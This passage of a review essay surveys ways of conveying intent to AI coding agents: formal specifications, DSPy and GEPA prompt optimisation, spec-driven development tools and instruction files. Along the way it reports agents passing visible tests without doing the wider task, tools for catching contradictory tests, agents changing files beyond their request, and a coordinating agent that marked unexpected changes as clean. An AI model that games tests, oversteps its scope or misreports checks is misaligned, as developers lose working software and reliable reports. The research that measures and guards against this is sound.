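| VERINA, *SpecGuard* | 96.3% proved equivalent to the reference | not tested |
| CLEVER, original results | 1.9% proved equivalent to the reference | 8.7%, including writing the program |
| CLEVER, Sosso and colleagues | 41.6% proved equivalent to the reference, 98.8% judged valid | 92.3% of problems with a sound reference, including writing the program |

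The rows aren't strictly comparable because the newer agents could search Lean's libraries and fix errors over many steps, and the 98.8% combines several runs. Still, agents met CLEVER's full criterion on up to 59 of the 161 problems, compared with 1 originally. Proofs were the main obstacle in 2025, but they no longer seem to be for small problems. The vericoding benchmark, which covers Dafny, Verus and Lean, supplies the formal specification, so it tests only the later steps, not whether a model understood the prose.

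The difference between 98.8% and 41.6% comes mostly from disagreement over what the problems mean. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. An agent that formalised such a problem correctly couldn't prove its specification equivalent to the faulty reference.

Even for the 80 problems with sound references, Claude's first two runs produced a valid specification for 77 but matched the reference for only 61. When the two differed, Claude's specification and the reference were often both defensible readings of the same description. The researchers then asked Claude to specify every reasonable reading of each problem whose reference it hadn't matched in its second run. It wrote 290 specifications for 105 problems and matched the reference for 11 of those problems. The agents judged which specifications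 were valid, although the researchers inspected Claude's work.

In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) found similar disagreements over clinical trial eligibility rules. One copy of GPT-4.1-mini turned the numerical rules into a Dafny specification, and another wrote a program from the same text. The program met the specification for only 59.3% of the documents. In 26.4%, the two copies extracted incompatible limits for the same quantity, such as different minimum ages. The instructions probably caused some of the disagreement, because one copy had to follow the wording literally and the other had to infer what the doctors meant.

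In an earlier version, Maji gave both copies the same list of facts already extracted from the text. The program then met the specification on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. This is weak evidence that the facts were right, because any mistake in the list would have affected both the program and the specification.

### Proving that a task contradicts its tests

*SpecGuard* keeps the two sides apart when it checks a task against its tests:

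1. An AI agent reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean.
2. Another agent translates the tests into Lean.
3. A third connects the two, and Lean checks whether the specification fails any of the tests.

One task was to make the web framework Django print years with four digits, so that the year 1 becomes "0001". An altered test required "001". The specification added zeros to any year with fewer than four digits, and Lean confirmed that the specification's result differed from the one the test required, so any program that follows the specification must fail that test.

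The researchers tried this on 349 SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, made in the style of ImpossibleBench. They measured false alarms on the original tasks. For comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol also judged each task five times without writing a specification, and the majority decided:

| Method | Conflict found | Proved in Lean | Conflict missed | Inconclusive | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
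| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, judgement only | 60.2% | none | 39.8% | 0% | 2.3% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the formal method found slightly fewer conflicts than simple judgement. But when it missed a conflict, it usually reported an inconclusive result, while the judge approved the task. Holding back every inconclusive task as well would stop about 92% of the contradictory tasks, but also roughly 24% of the good ones.

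A proof covers only the Lean versions of the description and the tests, and those versions can be wrong. A reviewer checked 60 proofs of real conflicts and judged 52 to be faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. In one case, an altered test required an error when the drawing library Matplotlib saved a figure. The connecting code reported a failed test without checking what the test required, so Lean would have accepted the same proof whatever that requirement was. Of 99 wrong verdicts the researchers examined, most came from this connecting step and none from Lean's checking.

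*SpecGuard* did less well on 22 contradictions that people had reported on GitHub. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it found nine, missed one and was inconclusive on twelve.

In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test couldn't be checked against the description because the description never mentioned the behaviour being tested. For example, one description was about stacking matrices, but the altered test was about multiplying them. An inconclusive result is correct in these cases, because translating the description into Lean doesn't add the missing requirement.

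### Is a contract easier to check than the code?

All of these methods depend on information they don't check. Lahiri's completeness score needs correct outputs, CLEVER needs a correct reference, and *SpecGuard* assumes that the description is right. Only the user can confirm that these are correct, which is a serious objection to the idea that formal specifications solve the problem of misunderstanding.

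A contract is often shorter than the code, and a common argument is that this makes it easier for the user to check. In VERINA, the median specification has four lines and the median program has nine. But the longest specification has 62 lines, while the longest program has 38. For the [1,3,4] reading, one line of Python can be enough, while the full contract needs three conditions.

Short contracts can also be hard to read correctly. The shared-elements contract has only two conditions, and reviewers still missed the gap in it. Half of CLEVER's reference specifications had errors, even though people wrote them for a benchmark. None of these studies compared how well users check contracts with how well they check code, so the reply is plausible but untested here. The reply is weakest for people who can't read Dafny or Lean.

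The reply is more convincing for contracts that cover only part of a goal. Anyone who asked for text wrapped to a given width can confirm that no line should be longer. That condition leaves most of the goal unspecified, but it is easy to get right and software can check it on every run. Users can also check a formal contract, unlike prose, by looking at outputs it accepts. Even if they can't follow the logic, they can see that an output such as [4,3,1,1] is wrong.

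Contracts can help a model write the code as well as check it. Ye and colleagues found that models wrote more correct programs when they received the reference specification along with the description, even though the descriptions were already detailed.

### Goals that are hard to formalise

Contracts work best for functions that take values and return a result, but much of what people want from software doesn't fit this pattern. For example, a stack should return the last item added to it, but that requirement links two functions, one that adds items and one that removes them. Endres and colleagues point out that a postcondition on either function needs extra variables to express this requirement.

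Lahiri questions what a postcondition would mean for a program that responds to events as they arrive, or one that trains an AI model. Requests to change existing software are also hard to specify. If a developer asks an agent to "add caching" (storing results for reuse), the program should return the same results as before, so a contract on the results alone would accept a program with no cache. The developer would also have to specify the speed or the number of repeated calculations, and how out of date a stored result can be.

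Other goals depend on human judgement. A contract for a "friendly email" could require a greeting and fewer than 100 words, but a rude email can meet both conditions.

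## What do declarative prompt programs specify?

Declarative prompt programs make use of people's ability to recognise qualities that a contract can't define, such as friendliness in an email. The developer states a model call's inputs and outputs, collects sample inputs, usually with the right answers, and writes a *metric*, which is code that scores each output. Software then searches for a prompt that scores well.

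Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy*, divide such a program into three parts:

- A *signature* names the inputs and outputs. DSPy turns the names into an instruction, so `english_document -> french_translation` is enough to request a translation.
- A *module* determines how to call the model. One module asks for the output directly, and another has the model reason first. A developer can switch between them without changing the signature.
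- An *optimiser* tries out instructions, demonstrations or both, and keeps the ones that score best on the sample data.

### Sorting support emails

DSPy's *Tutorial* on extracting information uses 200 emails to a company that cleans and maintains buildings. Each email comes with the correct urgency, sentiment and categories. In shorthand, the signature for urgency is:

`message -> urgency: Literal["low", "medium", "high"]`

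The accompanying instruction, "Read the provided message and determine the urgency," doesn't explain what counts as urgent. A customer who asks for "prompt assistance" may be in a hurry or just polite, and only the labelled emails can show how the company would treat the request.

Two more signatures ask for the sentiment and for any of ten categories that apply, such as emergency repairs. The metric averages the three results:

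score = (urgency + sentiment + categories) ÷ 3

Urgency and sentiment each score 1 if they match the label and 0 otherwise. The category score is the share of the ten categories that the program correctly includes or leaves out.

The small model GPT-4.1 nano scored 75.4% on 68 test emails with the original instructions and 87.0% with the optimised ones. The new urgency prompt defines each level and lists signs of high urgency, including gas leaks and power cuts. It also includes instructions not to raise the urgency because of polite phrases like "prompt assistance", and to choose "low" in unclear cases with no sign of risk or time pressure.

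Some of these rules probably reflect the labels, and others may come from the general knowledge of GPT-5, which wrote the prompt. The prompt doesn't show which are which, so a developer who disagrees with a rule has to check it against the labeled emails.

### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

The optimiser in this example is GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe in *GEPA*. Many optimisers learn only from scores, but GEPA also uses written feedback, such as a note that the model chose "medium" when the right answer was "low". It works as follows:

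1. GEPA scores the original program on a validation set, in this case 66 emails.
2. It picks a version of the program to improve. It chooses among versions that have the best score so far on at least one validation email, favouring those that lead on more emails.
3. It runs that version on a few training emails (three in the tutorial) and collects the model's reasoning, answers, scores and feedback.
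4. A second model reads this material and rewrites one module's instruction.
5. GEPA runs the new version on the same few emails. If the score improves, it keeps the version and scores it on the whole validation set. Otherwise, it discards it.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has used up its budget, then returns the version with the highest average on the validation set.

In the tutorial's first round, GPT-5 wrote a page of sensible-looking rules for urgency. The score on the three emails stayed the same, so GEPA discarded the rules.

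Keeping versions that do well on only a few inputs stops the search from getting stuck on one early success. In a test with the model Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks, this method raised the average score by 12.4 percentage points, compared with 6.1 points when the optimiser always worked on the best version. GEPA can now also optimise other text, including code and configuration files.

### Changing the metric

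The support-email metric penalises every urgency mistake equally. A program loses a third of a point for marking a gas leak as "low", and the same amount for marking a question about recycling as "medium". A company that worries about missed emergencies would need a different metric.

Suppose an optimiser has found two prompts for deciding which emails are emergencies. Prompt A tells the model to treat unclear cases as routine, and prompt B tells it to treat them as emergencies. These invented results are for 100 emails, 10 of them real emergencies:

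| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed | 4 | 0 |
| False alarms | 2 | 12 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 88% |
| Cost, if a missed emergency counts as 20 and a false alarm as 1 | 82 | 12 |

The optimiser returns prompt A if the metric is accuracy, and prompt B if it is a weighted count of errors in which a missed emergency counts for more than 2.5 false alarms. The signature, emails and labels are the same in both cases. The labels alone can't determine the weighting, so the developer has to decide roughly how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed emergency. With only ten emergencies in the sample, the weighted count also depends heavily on a few emails, so the developer would need more emergency emails to trust the result.

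Averaging the scores for several goals can hide a change that matters. One test email about a facility problem scored 0.667 both before and after optimisation. The original program labelled it high urgency and positive sentiment, and the optimised one labelled it medium urgency and neutral sentiment. Each program got the categories right and one of the other two labels wrong. The optimised prompt may therefore have corrected the sentiment but downgraded an urgent email, or corrected the urgency but got the sentiment wrong.

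*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) tried changing the metric for a model that answered questions from HotpotQA, a public benchmark, using supplied passages. Half of the training questions came with the wrong passages, so the right response to those was "I don't know". The researchers ran the optimiser MIPROv2 with six metrics. With three of them, including one that checked only for correct use of "I don't know", it returned the original prompt. The other three each led to a different new prompt. Chance may explain some of the differences, since these optimisers don't always find the same prompt twice.

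Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's metric to search for prompts that described the task correctly but made GPT-5 Mini worse at competition mathematics. GEPA found one that added trivia about honey and dolphins, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. The model ended most of its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

A metric can also accept outputs the developer didn't expect. Khattab and colleagues used the signature `question -> answer` for school mathematics problems, with a metric that read only the last number in the answer. The optimiser collected the model's successful outputs as demonstrations, which included the working in the answer field. With such demonstrations, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 25.2% to 61.7%. This was fine for the benchmark, but an app that displayed the answer field would show the working too. A developer who wanted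 only a number would have to check for that in the metric.

An optimiser cannot target a requirement that is missing from both the metric and the sample answers. This may partly explain why Yang and colleagues found that standard optimisers barely help with underspecified prompts.

### Constraints on the output

The list of three urgency levels in the signature is a simple *schema*, a description of the form an output must take. Software can reject any other value. A *grammar* defines which sequences of text are valid, and a system can enforce it while the model generates text, as in the type-constrained decoding described earlier. An *assertion* works like a postcondition checked at run time, except that the program can also prompt the model again if the check fails.

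Schemas and grammars guarantee a valid form, but the answer can still be wrong. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on chess puzzles. Jev 1.13, which selects from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, never made an illegal move but solved only 7.3% of the puzzles. Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor gave an illegal or unreadable move 9.0% of the time but solved 31.9%.

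An assertion can express part of the goal itself, such as a rule that any email mentioning a smell of gas must have high urgency. Such a rule is easy to check, but it would also apply to an email thanking the company for fixing last month's gas leak. Developers can put similar conditions in the metric. In an example from Khattab and colleagues, the metric accepts an answer only if it matches the label and appears word for word in one of the passages the program found. This prevents the optimiser from favouring prompts that produce the right answer from memory.

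The metric can also include practical limits. GEPA's *use cases* page describes how BAML, another tool for defining model calls, optimises for accuracy, speed and the amount of text together.

### How much does optimisation help?

The table compares scores with GEPA's prompts and with the original ones:

| Task | Model | Original | GEPA | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support emails | GPT-4.1 nano | 75.4% | 87.0% | DSPy |
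| Average of six benchmarks | Qwen3 8B | 45.2% | 54.9% | Agrawal and colleagues |
| Average of six benchmarks | GPT-4.1 Mini | 53.0% | 65.2% | Agrawal and colleagues |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5% | 10.4% | Lesort and colleagues |
| Chess puzzles | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% | 16.3% | Lesort and colleagues |
| Chess puzzles | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 27.0% | Lesort and colleagues |
| Chess puzzles | GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | 31.5% | Lesort and colleagues |

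The first three rows come from people connected with the software. Several of GEPA's creators, including Khattab, also worked on DSPy. The chess results are independent and much less impressive. Lesort and colleagues tried six optimisers on eight models, and only four models improved significantly with any of them. The largest gain was 7.6 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with the SIMBA optimiser. One optimiser that only adds demonstrations lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 31.7% to 23.2%. The researchers didn't adjust for dozens of comparisons, so a couple of the 14 significant improvements could be due to chance.

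The type of task probably explains some of the difference. "Find the best move" is already a clear goal, so a better prompt can only improve how well the model plays. Agrawal and colleagues' tasks had less explicit goals. In one, a program searches for documents, summarises what it finds and then writes a second search query. The original prompt only named the fields, and the name "query" doesn't indicate that the second search should look for something new. GEPA's prompt includes that instruction. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the second should look for the region. GPT-4.1 Mini's score on this benchmark rose from 38% to 69%.

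All of these comparisons start from very short prompts, so they don't show whether an optimiser would beat a careful person with the same sample data.

An optimised prompt can also fit the validation data better than new data. For the support emails, the improvement was 14.2 points on the validation set and 11.6 on the test set, which is a small difference for so few emails. More worryingly, Agrawal and colleagues found that a variant of GEPA that merges successful versions of a prompt lowered Qwen3 8B's score on an instruction-following benchmark from 36.9% to 28.2%. GEPA returns the version with the best validation score, so the new prompt must have done at least as well as the original on the validation data.

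A higher score may not lead to better results on the wider task either, just as coding agents can pass their visible tests without doing the wider task well. When Lesort and colleagues had three of the improved models play from ordinary opening positions, the average quality of their moves didn't improve significantly. Two lost by checkmate less often, but each played only 30 short games with each prompt.

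### Using the prompt with another model

Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts optimised for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points. Other studies have had less success:

- Lesort and colleagues tried 49 combinations of a prompt and a model it wasn't made for. Accuracy rose in 31 of them and fell in 16. The prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which had produced the largest gain, made five of the seven other models worse.
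- In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), accuracy on a language-reasoning benchmark changed by an average of −1.4% when models used each other's prompts.
- *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) found that prompts optimised for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and a few did worse than the originals.
- In *APO-DD* (2026), some prompts that had helped Qwen3.5-9B to separate overlapping conversations made Gemma-4-12B worse than it was with the starting prompt.

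Rerunning the optimiser after changing models makes sense, and the developer can reuse the signature, the sample data and the metric. This is an advantage over a handwritten prompt. Someone who has only the prompt may not remember why each sentence is there and has no automatic way to check whether the new model still does what they wanted.

### Is this programming?

DSPy's website tells developers to "Program, don't prompt". This fairly describes how developers using DSPy organise their work. They can change one part of a system without rewriting the others and measure whether the change helped. *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (2025) similarly argues that the time people spend perfecting a prompt is better spent on a dataset, a metric and an optimiser.

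But the signature still contains prose, and the model has to interpret the word "urgency" just as it would in a prompt. DSPy's optimisation step, which it calls "compiling", is also less like ordinary compiling than the name suggests. A normal compiler is supposed to preserve what a program does, whereas DSPy's optimisers change what it does to raise the score, and their results can differ noticeably from run to run. Khattab and colleagues compare modules to the layers of a neural network, and training a network is probably the better analogy. In both cases, the developer conveys most of the goal through labelled data and a measure of success.

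People can read a compiled prompt, unlike a trained network. GEPA's best chess prompts were in plain English and averaged about 2,100 to 3,600 characters. SIMBA's prompts for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite were shorter, but more than three-quarters of the text was examples, so a reader would have to work out the rule from them. Neither Agrawal and colleagues nor Lesort and colleagues tested whether users could understand the prompts or find mistakes in them.

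A careful reader could find a mistake in the support-email prompts. The prompt for categories lists only seven of the ten as "allowed categories", omitting emergency repairs and two others. The signature still includes all ten, and the optimised program assigned the other two omitted categories to some test emails, so the omission may have done little harm. But each email wrongly left out of the emergency category lowers the score by only a thirtieth of a point, so the program could miss every one and still score 87%.

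## Does spec-driven development help coding agents do what was wanted?

Spec-driven development starts from a document describing the feature a developer wants. Optimising a prompt instead takes sample data and a metric, which developers rarely have for a new feature. The leading tools for spec-driven development are GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro and Fission AI's OpenSpec. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found spec files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, and developers had added nearly all of these files since the start of 2025.

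### From request to code

The tools differ in detail, but a feature typically goes through five stages:

1. *Requirements.* The developer describes the feature, and the agent drafts a list of what the software should do and how to tell whether it works.
2. *Design.* The agent writes a technical plan, which covers things like components and data.
3. *Task list.* The agent breaks the plan into small steps.
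4. *Implementation.* The agent works through the steps and edits the code.
5. *Checks.* The agent runs tests or compares the finished code with the documents.

The table is based on Agarwal and colleagues' reading of the tools' documentation:

| | Spec Kit | Kiro | OpenSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one spec covers | One requested change | One feature | One part of the system, with a separate spec for each change |
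| Approval | The user starts each step | The user approves each phase | None required |
| Checks afterwards | On request | Optional tests based on the requirements | On request |
| What happens to the spec | The team decides | The team keeps it up to date | The tool merges the change into the main spec, then archives it |

Spec Kit also has a "constitution", a document of principles for the whole project. In *Introducing Consort*, Hartman (2026) points out that no software checks whether the agent follows it, and that Spec Kit includes tests only if the developer asks for them. Hartman built a competing tool, so he has a reason to stress these weaknesses, but Lahiri, who did not build one, also called Spec Kit's documents uncheckable.

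### One request as a requirement

Suppose a developer types "log people out if they walk away". A Kiro-style spec might begin with a user story: "As a customer, I want the site to log me out when I leave it open, so that nobody else can use my account." Acceptance criteria would follow:

- When a session has had no activity for 30 minutes, the system shall end the session.
- When a user opens a page after their session has ended, the system shall show the login page.
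- When the user logs in again, the system shall return them to the page they asked for.

These criteria specify the time limit and what the customer sees next, and a tester could check both, but they don't define what counts as activity. If an open page refreshes itself every minute and the agent counts that, the session will never end. If only clicks count, someone who spends 40 minutes reading a long contract will have to log in again. The criteria also leave out what happens to half-finished forms and whether a customer who walks away from a laptop should stay logged in on a phone.

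The developer never mentioned 30 minutes, so the agent must have chosen that number. If the developer had asked for the code directly, the agent would have made a similar choice in the code, where the developer might not have seen it. The spec makes the number easy to see, but this helps only if the developer reads the spec.

A model still has to interpret the words of a requirement, even in the precise-looking "when..., the system shall..." format. Agarwal and colleagues point out that an agent checking code against an ambiguous requirement may find nothing wrong, because several implementations fit. Both versions of "activity" would pass such a check.

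### What developers put in their specs

Agarwal and colleagues investigated how developers' habits differ from what the tools recommend. They analysed 99 Reddit posts and comments and interviewed 21 people, eight of whom had released a spec-driven development tool. They also studied 266 repositories from a corpus of 470,795 spec files. Each repository had at least ten stars and ten commits (saved changes) to its specs, which excluded most homework and abandoned experiments. OpenSpec accounts for 78.4% of the files in this sample, so the repository figures mostly describe OpenSpec users.

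The guidance for OpenSpec and Spec Kit is to keep implementation detail out of the spec and put it in the design or plan. From Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments of 1,000 specs, the researchers estimate that 77.6% of specs include such detail anyway and that it fills a section or more in 58.2%. Three-quarters of the specs with implementation detail name particular things in the code, such as functions, files or library versions.

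In the logout example, "store the time of the last click in the `last_seen` column" would be an implementation detail. If a programmer later renames the column, customers will still be logged out at the same time, but the spec will be wrong.

One team of developers added this detail where it thought the AI had "very low capability", and others added it to describe internal systems that the agent couldn't have known about. The advantage that *Skeleton Coding* found for code outlines gives these choices some support. Some of this detail may become unnecessary as models improve, but developers will still have to supply what a model can't guess, such as the error codes of a company's private software.

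Most developers also skipped specs for small tasks, bugs and urgent fixes, and an estimated 82% of the specs describe new features. A quick fix can still change what the software does, so it may leave an existing spec out of date.

### Who reads the specs?

Nearly all of the interviewees supplied the intent, had agents draft the specs and reviewed the result, but many didn't review it closely. Of the 13 interviewees who hadn't made a tool, six read specs only partly, four left the review mainly to other agents and three read them in full. Those three tended to work in organisations where several people reviewed specs together.

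The repositories show little sign of shared review. About 98.3% of the spec files with a recorded history have a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments attached to particular lines. People may have read or discussed the specs without leaving a trace on GitHub, so the interviews are better evidence of whether people read them, though the interviewees volunteered and are probably more careful than the average user.

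Skimming the spec is risky because a misreading in it can carry over into the code and the agent's own tests. A developer who reads in the spec that a page refresh counts as activity can object before the code is written.

Birgitta Böckeler raised a related concern in October 2025, in a review of Kiro, Spec Kit and a similar tool called Tessl. According to Hartman's summary, she argued that these tools can create too much to review and a false sense of control, and that discipline tends to disappear once the agent starts writing code. The later interviews support much of this. Some developers found long specs written by agents hard to read, and some approved a stage after only skimming its document. But five interviewees said specs reduced their reviewing or mental effort, in some cases because they could read a short spec instead of the code.

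### When the spec and the code disagree

Most interviewees said that their specs and code had diverged. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen, using the example of a session that should expire after 30 minutes:

- In *implementation drift*, the agent departs from the spec while implementing it. The spec requires 30 minutes, and the agent writes code that allows 60.
- In *spec decay*, the spec goes out of date as the code changes. The team later decides on 60 minutes and updates the code, but the spec still gives 30.

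In both cases, the spec gives 30 minutes and the code allows 60. An automatic check can find the mismatch, but somebody has to remember or work out which number the team wants. Decay is also hard to prevent, because one small change "might be related to 10 other features", as one interviewee put it. Some tools can compare the code with the spec on request, but a toolmaker said one such command worked only about half the time.

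In the repository sample, 81.5% of spec files have a single recorded commit. Much of this comes from how OpenSpec files its documents, so the figure is weaker evidence of outdated specs than it seems. OpenSpec writes a new spec for each change and then moves it to an archive, and the researchers' commit count restarts when a file moves. Of the archived specs, 95.4% have one commit, compared with 47.4% of the main specs that OpenSpec users are supposed to keep current. Even a main spec with one commit may be accurate if the feature hasn't changed.

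An outdated spec can mislead the next agent that reads it. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites an experiment with 320 runs of Claude Code and Codex on a project whose instruction file was out of date. Unless someone corrected them, the agents followed the file instead of the existing code in 90.1% of their choices. An agent working on the login page might therefore change the limit back to 30 minutes, treating the current limit as a bug.

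Abdo and Brom tried to prevent a kind of drift in which an agent changes files it has no reason to touch. They used their own workflow for nine features, including books and a research paper as well as software. The user had to approve every stage, and each task listed the files the agent could change. After each block of tasks, a coordinating agent compared the project's files with an earlier inventory and was supposed to stop if it found any unexpected change.

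The agents carrying out the tasks kept to their files almost perfectly, leaving one undeclared change in the project folder. The coordinating agent was less reliable: it recorded unexpected changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped after only four of them and marked some of the others as clean. Most of the 11 came from requests the researchers made partway through or from the surrounding software. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the workflow made the agents more careful. The check also looks only at which files have changed, so it would miss a mistake in the right file, such as an incorrect 60-minute limit.

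### Do agents do better with a spec?

Toolmakers promise better quality, more predictable results or faster delivery in their documentation. Of the 21 users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed, 18 said specs made agents' work more reliable, for example by reducing rework or letting an agent finish larger tasks with less supervision. But they had adopted specs while models were improving quickly, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the specs. One thought it had "largely to do with models becoming so much better".

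One team wrote on Reddit that working with specs used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long as working without them. After months of use, they "couldn't prove it improved the code". This is only one team's account, but it at least describes a direct comparison.

Hill's 2026 study of 88,052 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 119 open-source projects tests whether spec-driven development reduces defects. It identifies the practice by signs such as a linked issue, a mention of a design document or structured requirements in the description. Many projects did these things long before Spec Kit existed, so the study is less suited to testing whether agents do better with a spec than to testing whether documented changes have fewer defects.

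*Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) reports a controlled comparison in which the model MiniMax-M2.5 added 32 features to five open-source projects, both directly and with the full Spec Kit workflow. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the results from 1 to 5 on completeness, correctness, style and maintainability. The average score was 3.46 without specs and 3.51 with them, and the paper doesn't report a significance test for the difference. The workflow did better in three projects and worse in two. Runs with specs also had a longer time limit, 90 minutes instead of 40.

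The researchers then added steps that checked each document against the existing code, which raised the average score from 3.51 to 3.66. The improvement was statistically significant, but people didn't seem to notice it. In 60 blind votes on six of the features, 19 favored the version without the extra checks, eight favored the version with them and 33 were ties. Differences of about a tenth of a point in the AI's scores may therefore mean very little.

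In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) tested which parts of a spec matter. He wrote specs in Spec Kit's format for five bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, removed different sections, and had Kimi K3 attempt the tasks 2,700 times in total. No removal measurably changed how often the agent succeeded. But the agent had little room to improve, since it solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time.

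The agent spent 29.7% more with only the user story than with the full spec. This doesn't contradict the team on Reddit, because Smékal prepared the specs in advance and didn't count the cost of writing them.

Concrete cases seemed to help more than general statements. Smékal's full specs included scenarios in the "given, when, then" format. A scenario for the logout feature might be "given a session with no activity for 31 minutes, when the user opens a page, then the login page appears". Removing these scenarios made the agent take 7.0% more turns, while removing the general success criteria had no measurable effect. When the agent had little time to reason, the cheapest prompt for four of the five tasks was the raw output of a failing test, without a spec.

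Neither experiment tested how well a spec prevents misunderstandings. Smékal's tasks had a known right answer. Taghavi and Bhavani approved every plan automatically, whereas a developer with a goal in mind might have read the plan and noticed a mistake.

### Do standing instructions help?

More than 60,000 open-source repositories also have a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which gives coding agents instructions for every task in the project. It might list the commands for running tests or describe the team's preferred coding style.

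Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and files the agents generated themselves lowered it by 2%, but neither change was statistically significant. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, which had no developer-written files, generated files made almost no difference. Generated files raised costs by at least 20% on both sets of tasks, and the developers' files raised them by up to 19%.

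The agents did act on the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for installing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. Many of the files described how the project was organised, but this didn't help the agents find the relevant code sooner.

The tests probably missed some of the benefit of instruction files. A developer may want the agent to use uv even if the program works just as well without it, and the files clearly conveyed that preference. Gloaguen and colleagues had also used an AI to rewrite the task descriptions, because many of the originals were too vague to test. This left less for an instruction file to clarify. They recommend including only instructions that the agent couldn't find elsewhere in the project.

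A smaller experiment had a similar result. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) evaluated 288 runs on 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code's success rate was 53.3% without the instruction file and 55.6% with it, while Codex's was 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. With so few tasks, the experiment would often have missed even a large effect. Khatri examined some of the near misses and found that the agents had made engineering mistakes that the instruction file couldn't have prevented.

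One file did seem to save time by warning that the project's full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67. The comparison covers only a handful of tasks, but the warning is a plausible explanation for the drop.

### Is it the thinking that helps?

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit may come from developers working out the goal before handing it over, more than from the agent having a document to follow. One interviewee said that writing a spec "clarifies the objective even to yourself". Another reads the agent's draft and asks, "is that what I want?" Having a draft to react to can help developers who haven't decided what they want.

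Taghavi and Bhavani's results fit this explanation. In their experiment, nobody had to think about the specs, and the specs made little difference. This is weak support, though, because the scores may have been too crude to detect an improvement.

Other results suggest that the written text matters too. In *SpecFirst* (2026), one agent investigates how a program should behave and writes a spec, and another agent then builds the program. Pass rates rose for all the models tested, even though no person had clarified anything. But the required behaviour already existed for the agent to discover, so this tested research and organisation more than understanding of a user. Abdo and Brom also cite a pilot study of 76 pairs of tasks, in which Claude Code went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs when the prompt didn't state what was out of scope, and in none when it did.

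If the main benefit of writing a spec is the thinking it requires, many users may be missing it. Someone who lets an agent draft the spec and then skims it has done little more thinking than someone who types a one-line request. They might do better to answer a few questions about the feature instead of producing a document.

Agarwal and colleagues propose an experiment to settle this, in which developers tackle the same tasks in three ways:

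- They prompt the agent directly, without writing a spec.
- They write a spec but don't give it to the agent, then prompt it.
- They write a spec and give it to the agent.

If the two groups that wrote a spec do equally well, and better than the group that didn't, the benefit comes from the thinking that goes into writing one. If only the group that shares its spec with the agent does better, the benefit comes from the document. A result in between would mean that both matter. Developers who write a spec and then withhold it will probably write better prompts, which is part of the effect the experiment is meant to detect.

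The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with different model versions, since a document that helps a weak model may be unnecessary for a strong one. The direct-prompting group would also need as much time as the others, or the spec-writers might do better only because they spent longer. The tasks would have to start from goals that the developers hadn't already received in writing, because they could copy a written description into the spec without thinking about it. A fourth group, whose agents write and follow a spec that no person reads, would show how much of the benefit is possible without human thought.

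## How can a system find and ask about what was left open?

A developer who skims a long spec can easily miss the one line that misreads the goal. A system can also look for the gap itself and ask about it. The usual method has three steps:

1. Generate several candidate programs that fit everything the user has supplied.
2. Run them on many inputs to find one where their outputs differ, called a *distinguishing input*.
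3. Ask the user what should happen on that input, and discard the candidates that disagree with the answer.

For the remove-duplicates request, [1,2,3,2,4] is a distinguishing input because the two readings give different results, while [5,6,7] isn't because both readings leave it unchanged. The user doesn't have to read any code, or even know that the request was ambiguous.

### Which question to ask

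Suppose eight candidates remain, and each is equally likely to be the one the user wants. If four of them pass a proposed test and four fail it, four will remain whether the user says the test is right or wrong. If seven pass and one fails, the user will probably say it is right, which leaves seven. The average number left is

7/8 × 7 + 1/8 × 1 = 6.25.

The even split is better, and three in a row would reduce eight candidates to one. Asking the user to type the output can rule out candidates faster. If eight candidates give four different outputs, with two candidates producing each, one answer leaves only two candidates.

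Counting candidates can mislead if some are more likely than others. If one of the eight has a 50% chance of being right, a question that separates it from the other seven has a good chance of identifying the right candidate immediately.

Whichever question it chooses, the system can't detect a reading that none of its candidates follows.

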